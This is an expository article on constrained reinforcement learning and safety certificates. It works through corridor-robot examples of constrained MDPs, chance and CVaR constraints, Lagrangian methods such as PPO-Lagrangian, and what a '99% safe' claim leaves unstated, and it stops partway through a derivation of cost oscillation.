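# Constrained reinforcement learning and safety certificates: what each can promise

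## Reinforcement learning and the parts of a safety claim

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Engineers use it to train robots, game players and language models. A program that pursues only reward may do damage in the process. Two lines of research try to limit that damage, and both are described as safety, but they promise different things. Constrained reinforcement learning tries to keep a measure of harm, such as the number of collisions, under a limit while the program learns. A safety certificate is a proof or a statistical bound showing that one finished program fails with at most a stated probability.

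### A delivery robot in a corridor

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of states (the situations the system can be in), actions, transition probabilities and rewards. For example, a robot might carry parcels along a corridor of four squares: the mail room, a square beside an open stairwell, an ordinary square, and the office door. The state is the square the robot occupies, with one extra state for the bottom of the stairs. Beside the stairwell, the robot can drive or creep. If it drives, it reaches the next square with probability 0.99 and falls down the stairs with probability 0.01. If it creeps, it has an even chance of reaching the next square or staying put, and it never falls. From the mail room and the ordinary square, it always moves to the next square. Each step gives a reward of −1 to penalize delay, and reaching the door adds 10.

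In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto (2018) define "Markov" as a condition on the state. The probability of each next state and reward must depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. If worn wheels make the robot more likely to fall, its state must include wheel wear, and a calculation that leaves it out can get the probability of falling wrong.

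A policy is the rule by which the system chooses its action in each state, possibly at random with set probabilities. An episode is one run from the mail room to either the door or the bottom of the stairs. T is the number of steps in an episode, and K is the number of episodes. The return is the total reward of an episode, and the usual aim is to maximise the expected return, which is the average over all the ways the episode could go. A robot that always drives gets a return of 7 when it arrives and −2 when it falls, so its expected return is 0.99 × 7 + 0.01 × (−2) = 6.91. A robot that always creeps needs four steps on average, and its expected return is 6. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore favours driving, although a robot that drives falls down the stairs on average once in a hundred deliveries.

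Many problems also use a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a successful drive is worth −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 9 = 5.39 instead of 7. When γ is below 1, the sum stays finite even in a task that never ends, provided the rewards are bounded.

The obvious way to prevent the falls is to penalize them. Sutton and Barto do this in their example of a can-collecting robot, which receives a reward of −3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. In the corridor, creeping becomes the better policy only when the penalty exceeds 91 points, and a designer can't calculate that threshold without knowing the 1% in advance. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another reason to treat safety as more than a reward term: some violations are unacceptable even during training, before the penalty has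 taken effect.

### Why a learner has to make mistakes

That arithmetic used the transition probabilities, which a reinforcement learner normally doesn't know at the start. It has to run episodes and record the results. As Sutton and Barto explain in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook, it must try actions it has not selected before to find rewarding ones, and where outcomes are random it must try each action many times.

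Suppose the designer sets the penalty for a fall at 1,000. Driving is now worth −3.09 on average and creeping 6, so creeping is better. But the robot has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of driving past the stairwell 100 times without falling. If that happens, its average for driving will be 7, and driving will look better than creeping. Unless the robot has some other source of information, only a fall can correct that average.

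Rarer failures cause fewer accidents in training, so they are harder to learn about. If a fall happens once in 100,000 drives, a training run of 10,000 drives has a 90% chance of containing no falls. The learner then finishes with no recorded falls and a policy that will still fail occasionally. *VESPA* (2026) addresses this case by checking the trained policy mathematically. The check produces either a safety proof or a set of reachable regions where a later violation is inevitable. Ordinary training would enter these regions only by chance.

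An agent can have many accidents while it learns. In one experiment in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), a standard algorithm spent roughly 50,000 steps on grass, which counted as unsafe, before its performance levelled off. The finished policy still strayed onto the grass because it had been trained only to maximise return. Competing methods that learned only in a simulator had no unsafe steps in the real environment during training, though their later safety depends on how well the simulator matches that environment. Accidents tend to come early in training. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), the running total of violations flattened out as a standard learner converged.

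*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) contains a theorem about an extreme case, learners with a strong guarantee of approaching optimal behaviour in the long run. Under an assumption that, roughly, rules out near-maximal reward for ever, any event either happens to such a learner or becomes inaccessible to it, with probability 1. For example, the learner is eventually either destroyed or left unable to bring about its own destruction. The theorem assumes unlimited time and does not apply to a learner that settles for less than the optimum. Where it applies, no learner, however cleverly it explores, can guarantee optimal behaviour in an unknown environment and also always avoid disaster while keeping the power to cause it.

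*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three separate goals: a final policy that meets a safety threshold, a high expected reward, and few violations during training. Limiting violations during training can work against the other two goals, because a robot that never goes near an unfamiliar passage will not discover that it is faster or safer than the stairwell route.

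### What "99% safe" leaves out

The claim that the delivery robot is "99% safe" is incomplete unless it specifies the quantity it bounds, the policies it covers, the randomness it averages over, the time span it applies to, and the assumptions it relies on.

The quantity may be an average cost, a probability of failure or a worst case. One robot might scrape the wall once in every episode, while another has 99 clean episodes and then scrapes it 100 times in the next. Both average one scrape per episode. If any scrape is a violation, the probability of a violation in an episode is 100% for the first robot and 1% for the second, and neither meets a worst-case requirement of no scrapes. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common forms of requirement, from limits on average cost to conditions that must hold with probability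 1, and notes that the stricter forms usually reduce reward.

Discounting can make the quantity even less clear. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that if a failure has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the expected total cost is essentially the discounted probability of failure. With γ = 0.99, a fall 100 steps into an episode has a weight of only 0.37. A limit of 1% on the discounted figure would allow a true failure probability of 2.7% if all the falls came that late.

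A learner passes through many policies, and a safety claim may cover every policy it runs in training, only the final one, or a single frozen policy. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states explicitly that its method ensures safety only on convergence, not during learning. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats problems where the constraints must hold almost surely from the first training episode onwards. Most of the field is closer to the 2020 method. Among the algorithms in Wachi and colleagues' survey that learn by interaction under a limit on average cost, only DOPE has a guarantee that holds during training.

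Suppose a factory trains 100 robots, each on its own data. Every robot might fall in 1% of its episodes, or 99 robots might never fall while the last one falls every time. The average over robots and episodes is 1% in both cases, but a customer who buys one robot faces very different risks. Two numbers distinguish these cases. The violation probability ε is the chance that a single episode of a given policy breaks the safety requirement. The confidence 1 − β is the chance, over the data collected, that a statistical bound is correct. A safety claim of "99%" could refer to either 1 − ε or 1 − β.

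A safety claim also depends on the time span it covers. A violation probability of 1% per episode means 100 expected failures in 10,000 episodes. This holds in both training and deployment, even if one episode influences the next, because expected counts add. If the episodes are independent, the chance of completing all 10,000 without a failure is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Raising that chance to 99% requires a violation probability of about one in a million per episode. Risk also accumulates within an episode, so an independent 1% risk at each of 100 steps gives a 63% risk for the whole episode.

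Each of these figures depends on assumptions about the world. The corridor's 1% might hold for a dry floor, and the true rate can be higher even if the original arithmetic was correct. If the floor is wet one day in ten, and a wet floor raises the risk to 5%, the true rate is 1.4%, or about 140 falls in 10,000 deliveries.

Here is what the phrase could mean for 10,000 episodes of 100 steps each:

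| Reading of "99% safe" | What it allows |
|---|---|
| On average, 99% of time steps are safe | 10,000 unsafe steps in expectation, possibly one in every episode |
| Each episode is free of violations with probability 99% | 100 failed episodes in expectation |
| The entire run is free of violations with probability 99% | Usually no failures at all |
| There is 99% confidence that ε is at most 20% | Up to 2,000 expected failures, even if the bound is correct |
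| 99 in 100 training runs yield a policy that never fails | No failures for most buyers, perhaps 10,000 for an unlucky one |
| The final policy fails in 1% of episodes | 100 expected failures in deployment, and any number in training |

Some published claims have all five parts. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) prove one for an algorithm they use to train a humanoid robot and a drone. The quantity is the expected safety score for one episode, which the designer can use to limit average cost or the probability of leaving a safe region. The policies are all those the algorithm passes through in M updates, starting from a safe one. The randomness comes from both the episodes a policy could produce, over which the score is averaged, and the training data, over which the guarantee as a whole holds with probability at least 1 − Mδ,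 where δ is the risk of error allotted to each update. The time span is M updates, with episodes of fixed length. Even when the guarantee holds, the expected score may exceed its limit by a margin that depends on the bias and sampling error of the learner's estimates.

The proof requires small update steps, a smoothly varying constraint, a solvable optimisation problem at every update, and enough episodes to estimate the score. For scores between −1 and 1 and a sampling tolerance of 0.01, each update needs at least 2 ln(4/δ)/0.01² episodes. With 100 updates and an overall probability of 99%, δ is 0.0001, which gives about 212,000 episodes per update. A second condition grows with the number of parameters in the policy and can require far more. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not meet the conditions on episodes and step size, and that they have no tight figure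 for the bias. In simulation, their walking robot still violated its limits much less often than one trained with an ordinary algorithm, but the theorem does not guarantee that this measured result would hold under other conditions.

Constrained reinforcement learning and certificates specify the five parts of a safety claim differently. Constrained reinforcement learning usually bounds expected cost by a budget d, in a problem called a constrained Markov decision process. The bound applies to the policy the algorithm converges to and, in stricter versions, to every policy used during training. The expectation is over the environment's randomness, and the bound often holds only with some probability over the training data. The budget applies to an average episode, though some results bound the total overrun across all K training episodes. The main assumptions are that the cost measures the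 real harm and that the learner can estimate it well. A certificate bounds the violation probability ε of one frozen policy, typically over an episode of stated length. If the bound comes from a model of the environment, the probability is over the randomness in that model, and the bound is only as good as the model. If it comes from sampled episodes, it holds with confidence 1 − β, provided that deployment resembles the sampling conditions. Neither kind of certificate limits the number of accidents during training.

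## Constrained Markov decision processes: a limit on average cost

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second score to the delivery robot's problem. Besides a reward r(s, a), every action a in every state s has a cost c(s, a), a number that is never negative and measures harm. The designer also sets a budget d. The task is to find the policy that

maximises E[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d,

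where each sum runs over the T steps of an episode. E is the average over the starting state, the policy's own random choices and the randomness of the environment. Some versions discount later steps, but the undiscounted one is easier to interpret, and Vignola, Lee and colleagues use it in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A problem can also have several costs, each with its own budget.

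Eitan Altman set out the theory in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as minimizing delays and losses while maximizing throughput. One of the book's examples is a queue with a single server. An average suits a queue, where a long wait now and a short one later roughly cancel out, but it may not suit a robot beside a stairwell, because later safe steps don't undo a fall.

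### Why a known CMDP is a linear program

Early choices determine which states come up later, so the effect of changing one action depends on all the others. This makes it awkward to search directly for the best policy. The problem is much simpler if we solve instead for the policy's occupancy measure x(s, a), which is the expected number of times per episode that the policy takes action a in state s.

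In the corridor, the robot has a choice only beside the stairwell. Let D be the expected number of times it drives there and C the expected number of times it creeps. It arrives in that square once from the mail room, and it finds itself there again after half of its creeps. So D + C = 1 + ½C, which simplifies to D + ½C = 1. It reaches the ordinary square 0.99D + 0.5C times on average, and each such visit earns 9 points (10 for the door, minus 1 for the step). Every other step costs one point, so the expected return is

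−1 − D − C + 9(0.99D + 0.5C) = −1 + 7.91D + 3.5C.

Always driving (D = 1, C = 0) gives 6.91, and always creeping (D = 0, C = 2) gives 6, as before. The expected number of falls is 0.01D.

Now suppose the designer allows one fall in 250 deliveries, so that d = 0.004. Then D can be at most 0.4. Driving earns more reward than creeping, so the best solution has D = 0.4 and C = 1.2. Under the resulting policy, the robot drives with probability 0.4/1.6 = 0.25 each time it is beside the stairwell, and its expected return is 6.364.

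No penalty for falling would make this policy the only optimal one. If the penalty is less than 91 points per fall, the robot should always drive, and if it is more, the robot should always creep. At exactly 91 points, every mixture of the two scores the same. This number is also the Lagrange multiplier, the reward gained per extra fall allowed.

The method works for any CMDP with finitely many states and actions whose transition probabilities P are known. If μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, the problem is to

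maximise Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to Σ c(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ d and x(s, a) ≥ 0, with, for every state s in which the episode continues,

Σₐ x(s, a) = μ(s) + Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′).

The last line is a balance equation, which sets the expected number of actions taken in a state equal to the expected number of arrivals there. The objective and constraints are all linear in x, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves routinely. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) gives the version for episodes of fixed length, with a separate balance equation for each state at each step. Solving for x is equivalent to solving for a policy that chooses actions based on the current state and step, because every such policy has an x that satisfies the equations, and the division above recovers a policy from any x that satisfies them.

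With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the program has 10,000 unknowns, while there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ policies that pick one fixed action per state. If there are infinitely many states, the program has infinitely many unknowns. For that case, *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* replaces it with finite programs whose solutions converge to the right answer.

The linear program also explains why the robot tosses a coin. According to the lecture notes *Linear programming formulation*, a linear program with k constraints has a best solution with at most k nonzero unknowns. Without a budget, there is one constraint per state, so some optimal policy uses one action per state and never randomises. A budget adds one more constraint, so the policy may have to mix two actions in one state.

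With a budget, the optimal policy can also depend on the starting distribution μ, whereas without one the same policy can be optimal wherever episodes begin. Because μ enters the balance equations, as in the linear program of *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), it affects how much cost each part of the environment may use up. Suppose half of a robot's deliveries start from a mail room where the average cost is 0 and half from one where it is 2. The robot meets a budget of 1. If the first mail room closes, the average rises to 2 and the robot exceeds the budget, even though its policy and the corridors are the same.

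*On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that in some processes, a limit on expected frequencies leaves only one optimal policy, and that policy violates Bellman's principle of optimality, the rule that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state it has reached. Limits that apply to each run don't cause this violation.

### Two robots with the same average

In the earlier example, two robots each averaged one scrape per episode. Robot A still scrapes the wall once every episode, at a cost of 1, but Robot B's one bad episode in 100 is now a single crash with a cost of 100. Both average a cost of 1 per episode, so both meet a budget of 1.

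Suppose the building's owner adds a rule that the cost may exceed 10 in at most 0.5% of episodes. Robot A passes because its cost never exceeds 10, but Robot B fails because its cost exceeds 10 in 1% of episodes.

The budget does still limit bad episodes to some extent. Markov's inequality holds for any cost C that is never negative:

P(C ≥ b) ≤ E[C]/b.

With an average of 1, the chance of a cost of 10 or more is at most 10%, because if more than a tenth of episodes cost at least 10, those episodes alone would push the average above 1. The average alone gives no tighter bound, since a robot that costs 10 in one episode out of ten and nothing otherwise reaches this one exactly. Robot B likewise reaches the bound for a cost of 100 or more, which is 1%. The designer could enforce the owner's rule through the average by cutting the budget to 0.05, but that would also exclude robot A, whose cost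 never comes near 10.

Robot B's behaviour may even be optimal. Suppose a careful delivery earns 6 points at no cost, a delivery that hugs the wall earns 6.03 at a cost of 1, and a reckless one earns 10 at a cost of 100. Hugging the wall every time uses the whole budget and earns 6.03. Being careful 99% of the time and reckless 1% of the time uses the same budget but earns an average of 6.04, so the optimal policy for this CMDP is the one that sometimes crashes.

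In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) point out that an optimal CMDP policy can combine rare catastrophes with excessive caution the rest of the time. They trained a simulated car to reach a goal, once with a limit on average cost and once with a limit on the expected cost in excess of the budget. With the limit on average cost, the average finished slightly below the budget, but many episodes exceeded it and some cost more than twice the budget. Limiting the expected excess instead reduced it to almost zero, with a fairly small loss of reward.

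This can happen even without random accidents. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained learners to balance a double pendulum, a task in which the same action from the same position always has the same result. Two standard algorithms with a limit on average cost learned to put the task first from some starting positions and safety first from others. The average cost met the limit, but costs varied widely between episodes, and some episodes resembled those of a learner with no limit.

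### Stricter limits

The owner's rule is a chance constraint, P(C > b) ≤ δ, where δ is the highest violation probability the designer allows. Another version limits the probability of entering an unsafe state at any step of the episode. Wachi and colleagues call this a joint chance constraint and note that most work on it relies on approximations or extra assumptions because solving it directly is hard.

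A chance constraint limits how often bad episodes occur, but not how bad they are. If the owner allowed 1% instead of 0.5%, robot B would pass, even if its crash had a cost of ten million. The choice of threshold can also reverse the ranking. If at most 2% of episodes may have a nonzero cost, robot B passes and robot A fails, because every one of robot A's episodes has a cost.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes severity into account. It is the average cost of the worst episodes, for example the worst 5%. For robot A that is 1. For robot B, the worst 5% consists of the 1% with a crash and another 4% with no cost, so the average is 20. The general formula is

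CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)]/(1 − α) },

with α = 0.95 for the worst 5%. For robot B the minimum is at ν = 0, which gives 1/0.05 = 20. At α = 0 the formula reduces to the ordinary average, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the worst case. A limit on CVaR also implies a chance constraint. If the worst 5% of episodes cost at most 10 on average, no more than 5% can cost over 10.

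Per-step limits apply to each step's cost instead of the episode's total, and they can be average or strict. An average limit has the same weakness as the CMDP's. If both robots' accidents are equally likely at any of 100 steps, each robot has an expected cost of 0.01 at every step, so the limit can't distinguish them. A strict limit of 10 per step can, because robot B's crash exceeds it. But small costs can still add up under a strict limit. If robot B's bad episode consisted of 100 one-point scrapes, it would satisfy a per-step limit of 1 and still have a total cost of 100.

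An almost-sure limit requires the total to stay within the budget with probability 1. With a budget of 1, Robot A passes because its total never exceeds 1. Robot B fails, and would fail even if it crashed only once in a billion episodes.

| Requirement | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 1 | 1, passes | 1, passes |
| Cost above 10 in at most 0.5% of episodes | 0%, passes | 1%, fails |
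| Any cost in at most 2% of episodes | 100%, fails | 1%, passes |
| Worst 5% of episodes cost at most 10 on average | 1, passes | 20, fails |
| No step ever costs more than 10 | Passes | Fails |
| Total cost never exceeds 1 | Passes | Fails |

### Why chance constraints are harder to solve

An occupancy measure gives how often the robot takes each action in each state. A chance constraint depends on which of those actions happen in the same episode, and the occupancy measure doesn't include that information.

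Suppose a robot comes to two doors in turn. At each it can squeeze through, at a cost of 6, or go around at no cost, and the total cost should not exceed 10. One policy tosses a coin at the start and squeezes through either both doors or neither, so it breaks the limit in 50% of episodes. Another tosses a fresh coin at each door and breaks the limit in 25% of episodes. A third tosses one coin to choose which of the two doors to squeeze through, and it never breaks the limit. All three policies squeeze through each door half the time, so they have the same occupancy measure x and the same average cost of 6. Since their violation probabilities differ, the violation probability cannot be a function of x, linear or otherwise.

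The problem stays nonlinear even if the robot is restricted to policies that use only its present state. If it squeezes through the first door with probability p and the second with probability q, independently, the violation probability is p × q. The two policies that always squeeze through one door and never the other are safe, but the policy halfway between them (p = q = ½) fails a quarter of the time. If the designer allows 10%, the set of acceptable policies includes those two but not their midpoint, so it lacks the convexity that a linear program's feasible region always has. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, trace the difficulty to the same two features, the dependence on the whole trajectory and the lack of convexity.

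The remedy is to include the remaining budget in the state. After squeezing through the first door, the robot has 4 left, and after going round it has 10. If "second door with 4 left" and "second door with 10 left" count as different states, the robot can squeeze through in one and go round in the other. A violation then means reaching a state whose remaining budget is negative, and the probability of reaching a state is again linear in the occupancy measure. Lu and Yi prove that the state, the time and a rounded remaining budget suffice to compute the violation probability step by step, and they base a learning method on this result. Tracking the budget makes the problem larger. With a budget of 100 and costs in whole points, each state becomes 101 states plus one for overspending.

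Meeting an average budget doesn't require this memory. Moghimi and Ávila Pires use a theorem of Altman's to show that some optimal CMDP policy depends only on the current state. Under such a policy, a robot that has just crashed can behave exactly like one that hasn't crashed.

Sauté RL aims to keep total cost within a budget with probability 1 by tracking how much of the budget remains. It subtracts each step's cost from the budget, and once the balance is negative, it replaces the ordinary task cost with a penalty n at every step. With an infinite penalty, any policy that has a finite expected cost must stay within budget with probability 1, and Sootla and colleagues prove that an optimal policy of this kind also solves the almost-sure problem. Wachi and colleagues describe the same equivalence by treating a limit on total cost as a shrinking per-step limit, since no step may cost more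 than the remaining budget.

The penalty has to be finite in computation, so in practice the method only approximates the almost-sure limit. In the double-pendulum task, raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes that broke the limit, but some violations returned at 10,000 and 100,000, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems. When the remaining budget was removed from the state, the policy left part of the budget unused and performed worse. On a simpler pendulum task, three standard algorithms with the remaining budget added to the state stayed within the limit in every test episode. On a harder navigation task, a few episodes still broke it.

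Sootla and colleagues call the pendulum policies safe "with probability 1", but their test can't support that claim. They evaluated policies on 100 episodes, and a policy that breaks the limit once in 1,000 episodes would pass such a test 90% of the time. They also acknowledge that the method doesn't prevent violations during training.

### When average cost equals the probability of failure

The corridor's linear program needed none of this machinery, although its budget was in effect a limit on the probability of failure. A fall has a cost of 1, and the bottom of the stairs is an absorbing state, one that the robot can't leave and where it incurs no further cost. The total cost of an episode is therefore either 0 or 1, and

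E[C] = 0 × P(C = 0) + 1 × P(C = 1) = P(the robot falls).

The budget of 0.004 is a violation probability of 0.4%, and the policy that drives one time in four earns the most of all policies within that limit. So an average-cost constraint can exactly express a requirement on the probability of failure, and the linear program still solves the problem. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) relies on the same linearity to maximise the probability of one outcome while keeping the probability of another above a threshold.

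This answers much of the case against CMDPs. Robot B met the constraint because its designer gave a crash the same cost as 100 scrapes and set a budget that allowed one crash in 100 episodes. If crashes must not happen, the designer can give them their own cost of 1 and their own budget of, say, 0.0001.

The encoding works only if the cost is charged at most once per episode. If the episode continues after a failure, the state needs a flag that records whether one has already happened, which at most doubles the number of states. Charging for every unsafe step instead limits the expected number of unsafe steps. That number is never lower than the violation probability, so meeting the limit still guarantees the same limit on the probability, but it can be stricter than necessary. For example, a robot that spends 20 steps on the grass in 1% of its episodes has a violation probability of 0.01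 and an expected count of 0.2 unsafe steps. A limit of 0.01 on the count would allow this in only 1 of every 2,000 episodes.

The exact encoding is also harder to learn from, since it gives no signal until something fails. Mestres and colleagues found that this kind of all-or-nothing constraint tended to stall learning, possibly for that reason. In their robot experiments, they instead used a smoothed per-step cost that rises as the robot nears the edge of the safe region.

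With discounting, the expected cost no longer equals the probability of failure, because a failure at step τ counts as γ^τ instead of 1. The constraint then limits E[γ^τ], where episodes that never fail contribute zero. This is what the probability of failure would be if every episode had an extra 1 − γ chance of ending harmlessly at each step. For γ = 0.99, such episodes would last about 100 steps on average.

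The discounted cost can therefore rank policies in the wrong order. A policy that fails at step 10 in 1% of episodes scores 0.0090, while one that fails at step 200 in 5% of episodes scores 0.0067 and looks safer. An optimiser can thus meet its budget by postponing failures instead of preventing them.

When every episode has a known maximum length, the designer can correct for this. A failure by step T weighs at least γ^T, so the true violation probability is at most the discounted cost divided by γ^T. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 0.37% guarantees a violation probability of at most 1% over 100 steps. Mestres and colleagues derive a similar correction for their per-step cost. Without it, and again with γ = 0.99, a 1% target guarantees only about 1.7% over 100 steps and about 30% over 500 steps, the length of their humanoid robot's episodes. They used a discount anyway because it worked better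 in practice.

So with the right encoding, a CMDP can impose the same inequality that a certificate proves. But the corridor policy's 0.4% assumes a 1% risk per drive. If the true risk is 2%, the same policy leads to falls in 0.8% of deliveries. A reinforcement learner isn't given the risk per drive, so it must estimate its policy's cost from its own episodes while the policy keeps changing.

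## How learning algorithms enforce a cost limit

In the corridor, driving and creeping are equally good when the penalty for a fall is 91 points. The linear program calculates that penalty from the transition probabilities. A reinforcement learner doesn't have those probabilities, but it can find the penalty by trial and error, raising it while episodes exceed the cost limit and lowering it while they fall below the limit. This is the Lagrangian method, the most common way to solve a CMDP by learning. Engineers have also applied it to language models under the name Safe RLHF.

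### A price on cost

Let J(π) be the expected reward of a policy π and J_C(π) its expected cost. The Lagrangian combines them into one score,

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

where the multiplier λ, which is never negative, is the price of one unit of cost. While λ stays fixed, maximising this score is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each step earns r − λc, so any standard algorithm can work on it. After each batch of episodes, the learner adjusts the price:

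λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_C − d)).

Here Ĵ_C is the average cost in the batch, and η sets how fast the price moves.

In an example with a single decision, the risky action has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, the safe action has a reward of 2 and no cost, and the limit on expected cost is 0.3. A policy that chooses the risky action with probability p has an expected reward of 2 + 8p and an expected cost of p. The best policy within the limit therefore chooses the risky action 30% of the time and has an expected reward of 4.4.

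With a penalty of λ per unit of cost, the risky action scores 10 − λ and the safe one scores 2, so the correct penalty is 8, which makes them equal. At 7.99, the learner scores highest by always taking the risky action, which incurs more than three times the cost limit. At 8.01, it scores highest by never taking the risky action, and its reward is only 2. At exactly 8, every value of p scores the same, so the learner has no reason to choose 30% even with the correct penalty.

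Suppose the price starts at 0, η is 1, and the learner always switches at once to whichever action is worth more. It takes the risk in each of the first 12 rounds, while the price climbs by 0.7 a round to 8.4. Then it plays safe for two rounds, the price drops to 7.8, and it takes the risk again. From then on its choices repeat every ten rounds, with three risky rounds and seven safe ones. Over each cycle the average reward is 4.4 and the average cost is 0.3, the same as under the optimal policy. But the learner never uses the optimal policy, since the policy it uses in any round has a cost of either 1 or 0.

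Each risky round exceeds the budget by 0.7. These overruns total 8.4 in the first 12 rounds and increase by 2.1 in every ten rounds after that. The strong violation is the sum of the overruns, without subtracting the amounts by which other rounds stay under budget. Here it grows without limit, although the average cost converges to the budget.

### The zero duality gap and its conditions

For each price λ, let g(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy can reach. In the example,

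g(λ) = max(10 − 0.7λ, 2 + 0.3λ).

For any λ ≥ 0, a policy that stays within the cost limit makes the term −λ(J_C − d) zero or positive, so g(λ) is an upper bound on the reward it can earn. The lowest upper bound is 4.4, at λ = 8. The best policy within the cost limit also earns 4.4, so the duality gap, which is the difference between the two, is zero here.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that this holds for CMDPs in general if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy has an expected cost strictly below the budget. The second requirement is known as Slater's condition, and always playing safe satisfies it in the example.

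The result isn't obvious, because expected reward is not a concave function of the policy, and problems without that property often have a duality gap. The proof uses the fact that averaging the occupancy measures of two policies gives the occupancy measure of a third, whose reward and cost are the same average of theirs. The best reward is therefore a concave function of the budget. A straight line can touch the graph of such a function from above at any point, and the slope of that line is the Lagrange multiplier. In the example, the best reward is 2 + 8d for budgets d between 0 and 1, so the slope is 8 throughout.

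The theorem covers all policies, including randomised ones. If the learner had to choose the same action every time, the best policy within the budget would earn 2, while the lowest value of g would still be 4.4, leaving a gap of 2.4. A gap can also occur when the transition probabilities are uncertain and the constraint must hold for the worst of them. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap disappears once the range of possible probabilities shrinks to a single value.

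A neural network can't represent every policy, so Paternain and colleagues also bound the loss from using one. Suppose the network can match any policy to within κ in every state, where κ is the summed difference in action probabilities. The value found through prices is then at most

(B₀ + λB)κ/(1 − γ)

below the optimum. B₀ and B are the largest reward and cost of a single step, and λ is the right price for a slightly tighter budget. If B₀ and B are both 1, λ is 8, κ is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the loss is at most 9, in a problem where the highest conceivable return is 100. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that the networks in common use often don't meet the condition, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the spread, of a single distribution. Such a network can't toss a coin between driving fast and creeping. It can only choose speeds scattered around one average.

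The convergence theorem of Paternain and colleagues also makes a demanding assumption, that the learner comes close to the best possible score at each value of the multiplier λ before λ changes again. The number of multiplier updates is then at most (λ₀ − λ*)²/(2ηa), where λ₀ is the starting multiplier, λ* the right one, η the step size and a the desired accuracy. Going from 0 to 8 with η = 0.1 and a = 0.1 could take 3,200 updates, each preceded by a nearly complete training run. Practical algorithms instead make one small policy update per multiplier update. In a gridworld with a safe and an unsafe bridge, Paternain and colleagues found that this shortcut still led the learner to the safe bridge, though the duality gap closed more slowly than with exact optimisation.

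This theorem guarantees that the value g(λ) converges, but the policy may keep switching. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate this with a patrol robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region. Tossing a fair coin at every step is optimal. With the right multipliers λ, all policies tie, and with any others, the best policy neglects at least one region. So a designer can't stop the algorithm at an arbitrary iteration and expect the current policy to be nearly optimal.

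Their remedy is to keep updating the Lagrange multipliers after deployment and to give the policy their current values as inputs. Under assumptions similar to Paternain's, the robot then meets each requirement on its long-run average with probability 1. In a test with four regions, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. This suits a quota the robot can catch up on later. However, the deployed behaviour keeps changing with the multipliers, so anyone certifying it has to treat them as part of the system's state.

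### PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian applies the method to neural networks. PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, is a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. For each action in a batch, it estimates the advantage A, or how much more reward the action leads to than the policy's average from the same state. It makes actions with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set percentage, often 20%, in one update.

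PPO-Lagrangian estimates a second advantage, A_C, for cost and trains on A − λA_C. If overtaking a slow trolley gains the robot 4 points of reward but adds 0.5 to the expected cost, the combined advantage is 1.5 when λ is 5, which encourages overtaking, and −1 when λ is 10, which discourages it. A high λ would also make the updates very large, so *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) divides the whole expression by 1 + λ.

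Clipping keeps the new policy close to the old one, but no step of the algorithm checks what the new policy will cost. The Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty for cost, rises only after high-cost episodes. Stooke and colleagues point out that the known convergence proofs add to this delay by requiring the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. Many policies may exceed the limit before the multiplier is large enough to bring the cost down.

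Rare failures also make the penalty weight unreliable. Suppose the budget allows one failure in 1,000 episodes and a policy fails in one of 100. The policy has a 37% chance of completing a batch of 100 episodes without a failure. The algorithm then lowers the penalty weight, even though the policy fails ten times as often as the budget allows.

### Why the cost oscillates, and how PID control damps it

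In the one-decision example, the policy jumped between extremes because the learner switched actions at once. A neural network changes gradually, but that alone doesn't stop the oscillation. If p follows the slope of L, it changes at a rate of 8 − λ, while λ changes at a rate of η(p − 0.3). Differentiating the first rate and substituting the second gives

p″ = −η(p − 0.3).

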